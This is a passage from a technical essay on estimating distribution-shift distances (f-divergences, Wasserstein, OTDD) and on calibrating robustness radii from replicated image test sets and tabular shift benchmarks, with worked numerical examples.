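A more recent method, from *Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics* (2026), compares each item from one distribution with K items from the other and records its rank among them. If the distributions are identical, every rank is equally likely, so the divergence of the ranks from a uniform distribution measures the shift. Ranking is another way of summarising the data, so the result is at most the full divergence. In one dimension, the method has an error guarantee that doesn't assume smooth densities. With K = 9 and 10,000 samples from each distribution, the guaranteed upper bound on the average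 error for total variation is 0.25, which is too coarse for most purposes, though the actual error may be much smaller.

### Transport between samples

Estimating a Wasserstein distance starts with choosing a distance between items and computing it for every pair of one source and one target item. The next step is to find the way of moving the source sample onto the target sample that minimizes the total distance (or squared distance, for Wasserstein-2). This is a linear program, and the time to solve it grows with the cube of the sample size. A common shortcut adds an entropy penalty, which lets the Sinkhorn algorithm solve the problem much faster but less accurately.

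The computed distance is correct for the two samples but overestimates the distance between the distributions. In a space of d dimensions, n points leave gaps of about n^(−1/d) between neighbours, so even two samples from the same distribution lie roughly that far apart. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) write that, in robust optimization, a Wasserstein ball around n data points needs a radius of order n^(−1/max(2, d)) just to contain the distribution that produced them. Ignoring constants, the radius for 10,000 points is 0.40 in ten dimensions and 0.91 in a hundred, and for a million points it is 0.25 and 0.87. Halving the error in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as much data.

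This error can easily hide a real shift. For example, if two samples of 10,000 points come from the same standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, a typical point's nearest neighbour in the other sample is about 11 units away. The estimated distance is therefore at least about 11, although the true distance is zero. If the target mean then moves by one standard deviation along one coordinate, the true distance becomes 1, but the estimate rises by only about 0.05.

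A measured distance therefore needs a baseline, and the simplest is the distance between two random halves of the source data. It should be compared with the distance between half of the source and half of the target, because smaller samples lie further apart and the sample sizes must match. Hore and Barber use this idea to derive a formal lower bound on a smoothed version of total variation. They subtract the split-half distances of both datasets, and a margin for chance, from the distance between the datasets. The same reasoning holds for W₁, but in the 100-dimensional example the bound would be zero, because the two baselines together far exceed the measured distance. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use half-samples to correct the estimate of an entropy-penalised transport distance, and prove that the corrected estimate concentrates around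 the true value.

### Gaussian approximations and the Optimal Transport Dataset Distance

Another way to reduce the computation is to treat each dataset as a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance matrix as the data. The Wasserstein distance with exponent 2 then has a closed formula. In one dimension it is √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²), where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. For example, the distance between a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and one with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 is about 1.41.

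For data that are not normal, the formula gives a lower bound, the smallest distance that the means and covariances allow. This bound is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and covariance, even if their shapes are very different. Comparing only means is even coarser. In *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, Kulinski and Inouye (2023) call this the standard practice for tabular data. Spini gives the example of an income distribution that spreads out around an unchanged mean. Such a shift could reverse the average effect of a policy that helps people on low incomes and harms people on high incomes, but comparing means would not detect it.

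These methods need a distance between labels if they are to compare labelled datasets, and there is no obvious distance between "cat" and "truck". Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, solve this by representing each label as the distribution of the inputs that carry it. The distance between two labels is the Wasserstein distance between those distributions. With exponent 2, the distance between an item (x, y) in one dataset and (x′, y′) in the other is

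√(d(x, x′)² + W₂(inputs labelled y, inputs labelled y′)²).

The Optimal Transport Dataset Distance is the smallest average distance between matched examples over all ways of matching the two datasets, where the distance between two examples combines the distance between their inputs and the distance between their labels. For example, suppose inputs are single numbers, "cat" inputs in one dataset have mean 0, "dog" inputs in the other have mean 3, and both have the same spread. The distance between the labels is 3, so the distance between a cat at 1 and a dog at 2 is √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. The method doesn't require training a model, and the datasets don't need to share any labels.

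In the worst case, the time to compute exact label distances grows with the fifth power of the dataset's size. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi therefore approximate the inputs of each label by a normal distribution, and prove that the resulting distance never exceeds the exact one. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) reduces computing time further by using one-dimensional projections of the data.

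Alvarez-Melis and Fusi intended the distance to predict how well a model transfers from one dataset to another, and across several image and text collections, a smaller distance went with more successful transfer. The distance has a serious gap as a radius for a failure guarantee, because each label enters the calculation only through its inputs. If the target data are identical to the source data except that the names "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the dataset distance is zero, but a classifier that was perfect on the source data would get every cat and dog wrong.

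Chen and Xia measure conditional shift more directly. The probability of a label given an input is undefined in a dataset where that input never occurs, so comparing the datasets at the same input fails when their supports differ. Chen and Xia instead match source inputs to nearby target inputs by entropy-penalised transport and average the distance between the label distributions of each matched pair. This requires target labels, which are often missing when a model is new to a site. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that without these labels, the change in how labels relate to inputs cannot be identified from the data.

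### Raw files, features and units

Two collections of photographs usually differ in ways that people barely notice, such as camera, resolution or file compression. A good classifier on the raw pixels can then identify the origin of nearly every image, so total variation is close to 1 and KL is very large or infinite, even though the pictures may show the same things. The same happens with text from two websites with different formatting. These values correctly measure how the files differ, but they predict a model's performance poorly.

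Researchers therefore usually run the data through a neural network first and compare the features it outputs. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, for example, convert sentences to vectors with the language model BERT. By the data-processing inequality, running the data through a network can lower a divergence but never raise it. The measured divergence depends on the network, since one that discards compression artefacts brings the datasets closer together and one that discards everything makes them identical.

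When the guarantee concerns a single model, the natural choice is to measure the divergence between the joint distributions of that model's last-layer features and the true labels. If the model's predictions depend on the input only through those features, then the features and the label determine whether it fails, so a limit on this divergence is sufficient. Differences in pixels that the model ignores do not count. The radius applies only to that model and has to be measured again after retraining.

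A Wasserstein distance depends on its metric, so changing the features, or just rescaling them, can raise or lower it. *TRACE* (2026) uses the distance between features as a stand-in for the distance between inputs, assuming that the feature map neither stretches nor shrinks any distance by more than a fixed factor. This assumption seems doubtful for ordinary image classifiers, which are trained to map very different pictures of a cat to similar features.

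### Why samples do not give an upper bound

Suppose one target item in a billion is of a kind that has probability zero under P. KL(Q‖P), chi-squared and Γ are then infinite. A dataset of 10,000 items will almost certainly contain no such item, so it will look just like data from a target without them. A method whose upper bound is valid 95% of the time for every pair of distributions must therefore return an infinite bound about 95% of the time, even if P and Q are the same.

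Adding one item in a billion changes total variation by only a billionth, but total variation has a similar problem with continuous data. If P′ is the uniform distribution over a trillion points drawn from a continuous distribution, and Q′ is the uniform distribution over another trillion points drawn from it, then P′ and Q′ have no point in common and their total variation distance is 1. But 10,000 samples from each would almost never contain a repeated point, and nobody could distinguish them from two samples of the original distribution. Hore and Barber prove that any upper confidence bound on total variation that is valid without assumptions at confidence level 1 − α must equal 1 with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even in one dimension and for arbitrarily large samples, provided that no single value has positive probability under both P and Q.

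One suggestion is to give up some resolution and estimate blurred total variation, which is the total variation distance between P and Q after adding random noise of a chosen width h to the data from both. An upper bound that holds with confidence 1 − α is the blurred distance between the two samples plus a margin of √(½ ln(1/α)·(1/n + 1/m)), where n and m are the sample sizes. The margin is 0.017 for two samples of 10,000 at 95% confidence.

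With blurring, the bound limits only the change in the probability of events defined on the noisy data. The failure rate on the original data can change by more than the bound, since the blurred distance is never larger than the true one. The method also works poorly in high dimensions, where points lie so far apart that a little noise leaves them isolated, and the blurred distance between two samples of the same distribution stays near 1. Adding enough noise to prevent this may also hide the shift. Hore and Barber show that the difficulty depends on the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary, so the method may still work for features that lie close to a low-dimensional plane.

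Assumptions about the distributions also help, but they have to be strong. *Deviation Inequalities for Rényi Divergence Estimators via Variational Expression* (2025) bounds the error of a KL estimate if the densities are smooth and their ratio is bounded. With n samples, the error shrinks as n^(−s/(d + 2s + 4)), where s, between 0 and 1, measures smoothness. In ten dimensions with s = 1, the exponent is −1/16, so halving the error takes about 65,000 times as much data. The condition on the ratio is also close to circular, because a bound Γ on dQ/dP already implies that KL(Q‖P) is at most ln Γ. For the Hellinger distance, Weber and colleagues call estimation from finite samples a largely open problem.

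For Wasserstein distance, an upper bound exists if the data are bounded or have light tails. By the triangle inequality, the true distance is at most the distance between the samples plus the distance from each sample to the distribution it came from. *TRACE* states a bound of this kind, but its constants depend on the unknown distributions, and in high dimensions the added terms shrink slowly as the samples grow. In its calculations, *TRACE* uses a fast approximation to the sample distance, which is an estimate and not an upper bound.

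This leaves the radius to judgement in most applications. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* requires someone to prescribe the radius or derive it from data as a valid upper confidence bound. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists the options of setting it from prior knowledge or additional validation data, or treating it as a parameter to vary. Li and colleagues compare two robust methods by assuming that the size or the direction of the shift is known. Prior knowledge could include measurements of past shifts in similar data, which would indicate a plausible radius, though the next shift could be larger.

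## How far do replicated test sets move?

A replicated test set is about the mildest natural shift that can be measured, because its collectors try to reproduce the source distribution. A radius too small to cover replications is probably also too small to cover a shift to a new hospital or country. The best-documented cases are the replications of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck.

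### Rebuilding the test sets

The makers of CIFAR-10 took their photographs from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million 32 × 32 pixel images filed under about 75,000 search keywords, and paid students to pick out the suitable ones. Recht and colleagues repeated both steps to build a new test set, CIFAR-10.1. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy in Tiny Images, so they could look up its keyword and match the original keyword frequencies, which can be unexpected (the most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber"). One author did the students' job, choosing about 9,000 candidates that CIFAR-10 had not used, and another checked the choices, as the original researchers had. They then drew 2,000 images from the approved candidates, removed near-duplicates, and ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

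For ImageNet, online workers saw grids of 48 photographs and marked those that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who mark it. Recht and colleagues estimated the distribution of selection frequency within each original class from the votes of at least ten workers per image, then drew ten new images per class to match it. ImageNetV2 usually refers to this matched set.

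Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. An earlier report on the CIFAR-10 replication, by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, gave drops of 4 to 10 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%
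- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Several alternative explanations for the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10 fail. About 800 of the 10,000 original test images are near-duplicates, mostly easy ones, but removing them would lower the score of a model with 93% accuracy by only 0.6 points, while the observed drop is 8 or 9. Retuning a network's training settings raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to at most 85.8%. Adding about 1,000 of the new images to the training data raised it from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another.

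The new images do not seem harder for people. Nine graduate students labelled roughly the hardest 5% of each CIFAR-10 test set, ranked by the models' errors, and on average scored 0.8 points better on the new images. The experiment included only 115 new images. For ImageNet, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites a separate study in which people were about equally accurate on the original and replicated sets.

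Random variation between training runs is also too small to matter. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with identical settings. The standard deviation of accuracy between copies was 0.034 points on ImageNet, 0.071 points on ImageNetV2, and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. By this indirect measure, ImageNetV2 is much closer to ImageNet than ImageNet-Sketch is.

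The rule for selecting images, however, matters a lot. Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates. Threshold0.7 contains only images that at least 70% of workers selected, and average accuracy on it was 3.2 points below the original. TopImages contains the ten most often selected images of each class, and average accuracy on it was 2.1 points above the original. The matched set was 11.8 points below. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet the accuracy gap between the easiest and the hardest is about as wide as the range across all the convolutional networks they tested that came after AlexNet (2012).

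### Noise in the selection

Engstrom and colleagues trace the bias they found in the ImageNet replication to noise in the selection frequencies. They compare the matching step to taking a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins, flipping each coin ten times, and keeping the fair coins that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will average five heads over the next ten flips.

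The Flickr candidates had not gone through the filtering that ImageNet's makers applied to the original images, so when a candidate and an ImageNet image both get eight votes out of ten, the candidate is more likely to owe its score to chance. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which selection frequencies follow a Beta(3, 2) distribution for ImageNet and a Beta(2, 2) distribution for Flickr. If n workers rate each image, the replicated set is a mixture, with a share of n/(n + 4) distributed like ImageNet and 4/(n + 4) like Flickr. With ten workers, the Flickr share is 29%. The total variation distance between the two Beta distributions is 0.19, so rating noise alone would leave the replicated set about 0.05 from the original in total variation. With 40 workers, the distance would be about 0.02.

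Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each image, with original and new images mixed in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%, with the new images slightly ahead. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching on the original votes with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

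To estimate how much of the drop this explains, they reweighted the new images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original images. Using the 40 votes directly reduced the average gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Forty votes give a noisy estimate of an image's selection frequency, so 5.7 overestimates the remaining gap. The jackknife, a standard correction for such bias, reduced it to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the underlying frequencies gave the final estimate of 3.6. The remaining gap could be smaller still, because the model ignores differences in how readily workers accept an image, and because the original images were approved by two groups of workers, years apart, while the new ones were approved by only one.

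The remeasured frequencies also give a lower bound on the shift that does not depend on any classifier. A random worker accepts the label of a random image with probability 0.852 for the original set and 0.807 for the new one. The data-processing inequality holds for randomized summaries of the data, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least the difference, 0.045.

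### A radius from the worst-covered slices

We can use these replications to test methods that choose a radius in advance. Cauchois and colleagues propose one such method for prediction sets. Each set contains every label whose score is below a threshold, and labels the model considers unlikely have high scores. Standard conformal prediction chooses the threshold so that about 95% of validation items have their true label in the set. The sets then have 95% coverage on new data from the same distribution, meaning that they contain the true label 95% of the time. The robust version raises the threshold by an amount that depends on the radius.

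The idea behind their choice of radius is that future data could shift at least as much as parts of the current data already differ from one another. The main procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction in the space of inputs and order the validation items along it.
2. Among all stretches of this ordering that contain at least a chosen share of the items, find the stretch with the lowest coverage.
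3. Repeat for many directions, and raise the threshold until the worst stretch has 95% coverage in at least a chosen share of the directions, such as 95%.
4. Convert the threshold into a radius, which is the largest one whose worst case the threshold still covers.

One simulated example used 5,000 directions and stretches of at least a third of the data. Suppose that prediction sets with 95% coverage overall cover only 88% of the worst-covered third of the data, and that raising the threshold until that third reaches 95% brings overall coverage to 98%. The radius must then be large enough for the miss rate to rise from 2% to 5%, which is a chi-squared divergence of 0.03²/(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.046.

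Two faster versions each use a single direction. One fits a linear regression of the scores on the inputs, using half of the validation data, and takes the direction in which the scores rise fastest. The other looks for the direction that best separates high scores from low ones.

The slices change only the mix of inputs, as in covariate shift, but the resulting ball covers any shift that moves the distribution of scores by no more than the radius. Each item's score is a single number, so with labelled target data the distance between score distributions is much easier to estimate than the distance between distributions of photographs. No such data exists before the shift happens, and Cauchois and colleagues call their method of estimating plausible shifts heuristic. A replicated test set may differ from the original in ways that no slice of the original does.

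Cauchois and colleagues first tested the robust sets on nine regression datasets from the public UCI repository, using shifts they constructed themselves. They split each dataset into thirds 50 times, fitted a random forest to one third, calibrated 95% prediction intervals on another, and reweighted the last to favour one end of its main direction of variation. Standard intervals often fell well short of 95% coverage, even under small shifts. For the robust sets, they fixed the radius at 0.01, roughly the median chi-squared divergence across datasets and reweighting strengths, instead of deriving it from slices.

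With this radius, average coverage was above 95% on five of the datasets, although their measured divergences were all larger than 0.01: 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and, for a dataset on airfoils, 3.65. On the other four the method worked less well, except on a dataset about aircraft ailerons, where coverage held. (The paper drops its factor of one half from chi-squared in places, so these values may or may not need doubling to match the definition used here.)

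The airfoil result shows how loose a worst-case bound can be. For a radius of 0.01, the robust intervals need a miss rate of about 3.2% on the source data. At a divergence of 3.65, the miss rate could rise to 37% in the worst case, but on average it stayed under 5%. The reweighting moved a lot of probability, but evidently not towards the inputs where the intervals fail.

For natural shifts, Cauchois and colleagues used CIFAR-10.1, the Threshold0.7 version of ImageNetV2, and QMNIST, which extends the MNIST collection of handwritten digits with 50,000 more test images. They trained a ResNet-50 on 70% of each original dataset, calibrated on the other 30%, and repeated this over 20 random splits. Standard sets fell short on all three:

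- On CIFAR-10.1, average coverage was 0.88 against a target of 0.95.
- On Threshold0.7, it was 0.80 against a target of 0.90.
- On QMNIST they expected a smaller shortfall, because classifiers lose less accuracy there.

They plot the results for the robust sets but do not state the numbers. They report that the robust sets covered more often than the standard ones on all three datasets and with all three ways of choosing the radius, and were not substantially larger. This is encouraging, since the methods used no information about how the new sets would differ. It is weaker evidence about the radius, because sets can reach their target coverage on a shift that lies outside the ball, as the airfoil example shows.

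### The smallest radius consistent with the failures

The smallest radius consistent with each of these shifts is the divergence between two coins, one with the old failure rate and one with the new. For the prediction sets on CIFAR-10.1, the miss rate rose from 0.05 to 0.12, so chi-squared is at least 0.07²/(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.103, and KL is at least 0.12 ln(0.12/0.05) + 0.88 ln(0.88/0.95) = 0.038. The table gives the same calculation for other models, using the accuracies Recht and colleagues report. The "best model" is the one with the highest accuracy on the original test set.

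| Shift and failure event | Old rate | New rate | TV at least | χ² at least | KL at least | Γ at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, random features (not a deep network) | 0.144 | 0.269 | 0.125 | 0.127 | 0.053 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10.1, ResNet-110 | 0.065 | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.113 | 0.043 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10.1, best model | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.053 | 0.018 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1, 95% prediction sets | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.038 | 2.4 |
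| ImageNetV2, AlexNet | 0.435 | 0.560 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.031 | 1.3 |
| ImageNetV2, ResNet-152 | 0.217 | 0.330 | 0.113 | 0.075 | 0.034 | 1.5 |
| ImageNetV2, best model | 0.171 | 0.278 | 0.107 | 0.081 | 0.035 | 1.6 |
| Threshold0.7, 90% prediction sets | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.044 | 2.0 |

Each row gives a lower bound based on one model's failures. The distance between two distributions of labelled images does not depend on the model tested, so the largest value in a column is the best lower bound for that pair of datasets. From the classification errors alone, CIFAR-10.1 is at least 0.125 from the original in total variation, 0.127 in chi-squared and 0.053 nats in KL, and Γ is at least 2.8. The prediction-set rows use a different source sample, a random 30% of the original data, so they do not combine exactly with the others.

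A radius taken from one model's failures can be too small for another model. The best CIFAR-10 model gives a chi-squared radius of 0.053. Within that radius, the worst-case error rate for ResNet-110 is 12.2%, but its actual error rate on the new images was 14.8%.

Allowing for sampling error lowers these figures. If we take the ends of the 95% intervals that bring ResNet-152's two accuracies closest together, the gap is 10.0 points instead of 11.3, chi-squared is at least 0.058 and KL is at least 0.027. The figures for the best CIFAR-10 model are less certain because it made only about 90 errors on the new images. The same calculation lowers its chi-squared bound from 0.053 to 0.016.

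How much shift a failure rate reveals depends on which failure is counted. Across the models that Recht and colleagues tested, top-1 accuracy on Threshold0.7 fell by only 3.2 points on average. For a model with a 22% error rate, this drop implies a chi-squared of at least 0.006, while the miss rate of the prediction sets implies at least 0.111 for the same images. Some of this difference may come from the training and data split that Cauchois and colleagues used, but a small drop in accuracy does not show that the distributions are close.

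Engstrom and colleagues' correction greatly reduces the radius. If ResNet-152's error rate had risen by 3.6 points instead of 11.3, the minimum chi-squared would fall from 0.075 to 0.008 and the minimum KL from 0.034 to 0.004. The corrected figure is a better estimate of how far a replication moves when its makers measure image quality precisely. But the uncorrected figure is more relevant to a guarantee about a deployed model, since nobody reweights the images a model receives to match the selection frequencies of its test set.

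### How much larger could the full distance be?

The full distance between the image distributions may be far larger than any of these minimums. Recht and colleagues checked this directly for CIFAR-10 by training classifiers to tell the two test sets apart, using 1,600 training images from each. The best of four networks was right on 53.1% of balanced held-out images, which corresponds to a total variation distance of at least 0.06. The 95% interval for its accuracy is 49.6% to 56.6%, so the result is also consistent with chance.

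This signal is much weaker than one might expect from photographs, probably because both sets came from the same small, uniformly formatted files. It is also weaker than the bound of 0.125 from the random-features model's errors. The network had little training data and received only the images, while a model's errors also depend on the labels. If part of the shift comes from which images the annotators accepted for a class, a network without class labels may miss it. The follow-up experiments for ImageNet did not include this test.

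Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of the accuracy drop, which they stress is not a true explanation. In the model, image difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a classifier with skill s labels an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The classifier's overall accuracy is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

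We can use this model to estimate how much of a shift might not show up in one classifier's errors. If only the mean difficulty changed, ResNet-152's accuracies imply that it rose by 0.34·√(σ² + 1). For any σ, the total variation distance between the two difficulty distributions is then at least 0.136, and the KL divergence is at least 0.058. If σ = 1, they are 0.19 and 0.117. The coin calculation gave minimums of 0.113 and 0.034, so even a shift in difficulty alone could have a KL divergence several times the minimum.

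### Better models

The accuracies above come from models of 2018 and earlier, and current classifiers make fewer errors on the original ImageNet images. As a rough extrapolation, the straight line predicts 79.7% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model with 90% on the original images. Recht and colleagues found that a line fits better after converting accuracies to normal quantiles, and such a line through AlexNet and the best model predicts about 82%. The straight line for CIFAR-10 was also too low for the best model, predicting 93.6% when the model reached 95.5%.

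Under either extrapolation, the error rate nearly doubles, from 10% to between 18% and 20%, and the minimum chi-squared is between 0.08 and 0.12. The best model in the table gave 0.081. A more accurate model can lose fewer points of accuracy and still need as large a radius, because chi-squared gives more weight to a change in a rare event. A model trained on web data could also have seen the replicated images, which have been public since 2019, so its accuracy gap could be small even though the distributions are as far apart as before.

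## How large are shifts between regions, years and groups in tabular data?

CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 were attempts to reproduce the source distribution, but when a model trained on one state's census records is used in another state, nobody has tried to match the two populations. In tabular data like these, each row is a record of something such as a person, a loan or a taxi ride, and each column is a recorded fact. We can more easily tell which part of the distribution shifted in tabular data than in photographs, because the labels are easy to count and the columns have names.

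### Fifteen tasks and how they were split

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from US surveys, hospital records, credit files and an online tutoring system. They split each dataset into source and target by the value of one variable. One task is to predict whether a worker earns at least $56,000, with New England as the target and the other census regions as the source. Another is to predict whether low-income people under 65 have public health insurance, with people without disabilities as the source and people with disabilities as the target. The sepsis task uses a patient's first 47 hours in intensive care as the source and later hours as the target.

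On each task, the shift gap was measured for the better of two tuned models, XGBoost and LightGBM, which are both standard models built from decision trees. The gaps run from −1.25 points for income to −34.49 points for ASSISTments, a tutoring system, where a model trained on about 700 schools predicts pupils' answers at ten others.

These gaps are larger than a typical split would produce, because Gardner and colleagues looked for splits that produce large gaps. They kept only datasets with a statistically significant gap. Where no split was the obvious choice, they held out each value of a plausible variable in turn and chose the split with the largest gap. Their sepsis data come from two hospitals, but splitting by hospital produced no gap, so they split by length of stay instead.

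### Three distances

Gardner and colleagues measure label shift as the squared difference between the source and target base rates, which are the shares of positive labels. For public insurance, the base rate goes from 22.4% to 63.6%, so the label distance is 0.412² = 0.170. This measure is looser than the strict definition of label shift, because a pure covariate shift can also change the base rate.

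The paper measures covariate shift with the Optimal Transport Dataset Distance, which includes a term for the labels and so isn't purely a distance between inputs.

For concept shift, another name for conditional shift, they train a small neural network on the source and pass both datasets through it. They then apply the normal approximation to the activations of one layer. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is

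‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂)).

This calculation never uses the target labels, so reversing all of them would completely change the relation of Y to X but leave the distance the same. It therefore seems better to read the distance as a second covariate distance, measured after the network has processed the inputs.

| Task | Target group | Shift gap (points) | Covariate distance | Concept distance | Base rate, source to target | Label distance |
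|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | Ten new schools | −34.49 | 24,055 | 1,137 | 69.5% to 43.7% | 0.067 |
| Home-equity loans | Borrowers with poor risk scores | −22.58 | 19 | 0.73 | 25.5% to 56.9% | 0.098 |
| Public insurance | People with disabilities | −14.46 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 22.4% to 63.6% | 0.170 |
| Hospital death after intensive care | Medicare and Medicaid patients | −6.30 | 64 billion | 43 billion | 8.5% to 12.4% | 0.0015 |
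| Sepsis | Stays beyond 47 hours | −6.05 | 6,610 | 8.4 | 1.2% to 7.5% | 0.0040 |
| Childhood lead | Children in poor families | −5.12 | 1.3 | 0.01 | 2.9% to 8.0% | 0.0026 |
| Unemployment | No high-school diploma | −1.28 | 75 | 13 million | 3.4% to 5.2% | 0.0003 |
| Income | New England | −1.25 | 31 | 1.4 | 32.1% to 39.8% | 0.0060 |

The covariate distances span more than ten orders of magnitude, probably because the tables differ in their units and number of columns. The distance for the intensive-care patients is billions of times larger than for the children in the lead study, but this does not show that the patients' data shifted that much more.

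### Why label shift tracks the gap

Across tasks and models, the label distance has a correlation of about 0.7 with the size of the gap, and Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation for the other two distances. The two intensive-care tasks dominate an ordinary correlation, but ranking the 15 tasks avoids that problem and gives the same conclusion. The rank correlation with the gap is 0.65 for the label distance, 0.19 for the covariate distance and 0.01 for the concept distance. With only 15 tasks, 0.19 is indistinguishable from zero. These figures use corrected label distances for diabetes and hypertension, because the published values appear to be swapped, judging by the base rates.

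The paper reports what looks like too high an R², above 0.99, for a regression of target accuracy on source accuracy and label distance. The same regression on the 15 baseline results gives about 0.80. Measuring variation from zero instead of from the mean gives about the reported value, which may explain the difference.

Part of the link between label distance and shift gap is arithmetic. When positive cases are rare, a model can score well by always answering "no", and it then fails on exactly the positive cases. On sepsis, most of the models scored 98.8% on the source and 92.5% on the target, and on childhood lead, nearly every model scored 97.1% and 92.0%. A rule that always answers "no" gets the same scores, so for these models the shift gap equals the change in base rate, regardless of how the inputs or their relation to the label changed.

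A model that uses the inputs can avoid some of the loss in accuracy. On the home-equity loans, XGBoost matched the always-"no" rule and fell from 74.5% to 43.1%. Under the same shift, CatBoost, a similar tree-based model, fell from 72.7% to 58.2%, less than half as many points. For hypertension, the base rate rose from 40.2% to 58.4%, but LightGBM lost only 4.4 points.

### Gaps as radii

The coin calculation used for the replicated test sets gives the smallest radius consistent with each gap. The label is also a summary of the data, so the change in its base rate gives another lower bound on the same distances.

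| Task and event | Source rate | Target rate | TV at least | χ² at least | KL at least | Γ at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments, LightGBM error | 0.064 | 0.409 | 0.345 | 1.99 | 0.487 | 6.4 |
| ASSISTments, wrong answer | 0.305 | 0.563 | 0.258 | 0.31 | 0.142 | 1.8 |
| Public insurance, XGBoost error | 0.195 | 0.339 | 0.144 | 0.13 | 0.057 | 1.7 |
| Public insurance, person is covered | 0.224 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.98 | 0.388 | 2.8 |
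| Sepsis, LightGBM error | 0.012 | 0.072 | 0.060 | 0.30 | 0.071 | 6.0 |
| Income, LightGBM error | 0.178 | 0.191 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 1.1 |
| Income, person earns over the threshold | 0.321 | 0.398 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 1.2 |

The ASSISTments shift has a chi-squared divergence of at least 2, about 16 times the largest lower bound for the re-collected image sets. That estimate comes from only ten schools, and another ten might give a very different number. By contrast, LightGBM's errors on income imply almost no shift. A chi-squared radius of 0.001 would let the share of high earners rise from 32.1% to at most about 33.6%, but the share in New England is 39.8%. A radius fitted to LightGBM's errors would therefore not contain the New England distribution.

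The sepsis row shows that the squared-difference label distance ignores how rare a label is. By that distance, the sepsis shift is about 40 times smaller than the public insurance shift, even though sepsis became six times as likely and public insurance only about three times as likely.

These are all lower bounds. If the full record includes the variable that defines the split, source and target share no rows, so total variation is 1 and KL is infinite. This is true for income and unemployment as well as ASSISTments, so these two measures are the same for the tasks with gaps near one point as for the task with a gap of 34.

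### Splitting the loss between inputs and outcomes

None of the three TableShift distances isolates a change in how Y depends on X. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure that change directly, using target labels, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Their benchmark, WhyShift, has 22 settings built from five datasets. Three datasets come from the US census survey and are used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has public health insurance, or lives at the same address as a year ago. The other two are used to predict whether a taxi ride lasts over 30 minutes and how severe a road accident is. Most settings use training data from one state or city and test data from others. Two use training data from 2010 and test data from 2014, 2017 and 2021, and two are artificial shifts in age.

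The method for splitting the loss, which Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky developed, is called DISDE. Comparing error rates person by person requires inputs that occur in both places, so the method defines a shared distribution of inputs, with density proportional to

p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the densities of the inputs in source and target. It is high only where both are high. The method then goes from source to target in three steps:

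1. Keep the source error rate for each kind of input, and change the mix of inputs from the source mix to the shared mix.
2. Keep the shared mix, and replace the source error rates with the target error rates.
3. Keep the target error rates, and change the shared mix to the target mix.

Steps 1 and 3 together are the loss due to the inputs, and step 2 is the loss due to Y given X.

Suppose 20% of source workers and 40% of target workers have irregular jobs. A model's error rate on irregular jobs is 30% in the source and 40% in the target, and on regular jobs it is 10% and 15%. The overall error rate rises from 14% to 25%. In the shared mix, 28% of jobs are irregular. Step 1 moves from the source mix to the shared mix, which raises the error rate from 14% to 15.6%. Step 2 keeps the shared mix but switches from the source error rates to the target ones, which raises it to 22%. Step 3 moves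 from the shared mix to the target mix, which raises it to 25%. So 6.4 of the 11 points come from the change in Y given X (step 2), and 4.6 from the change in inputs (steps 1 and 3).

The densities are unknown in real data, but a classifier that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs can replace them. With equal numbers of source and target records, each source record is weighted in proportion to the estimated probability that it came from the target, and each target record in proportion to the estimated probability that it came from the source. The weighted error rates estimate the error rates on the shared mix.

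### From California to Puerto Rico

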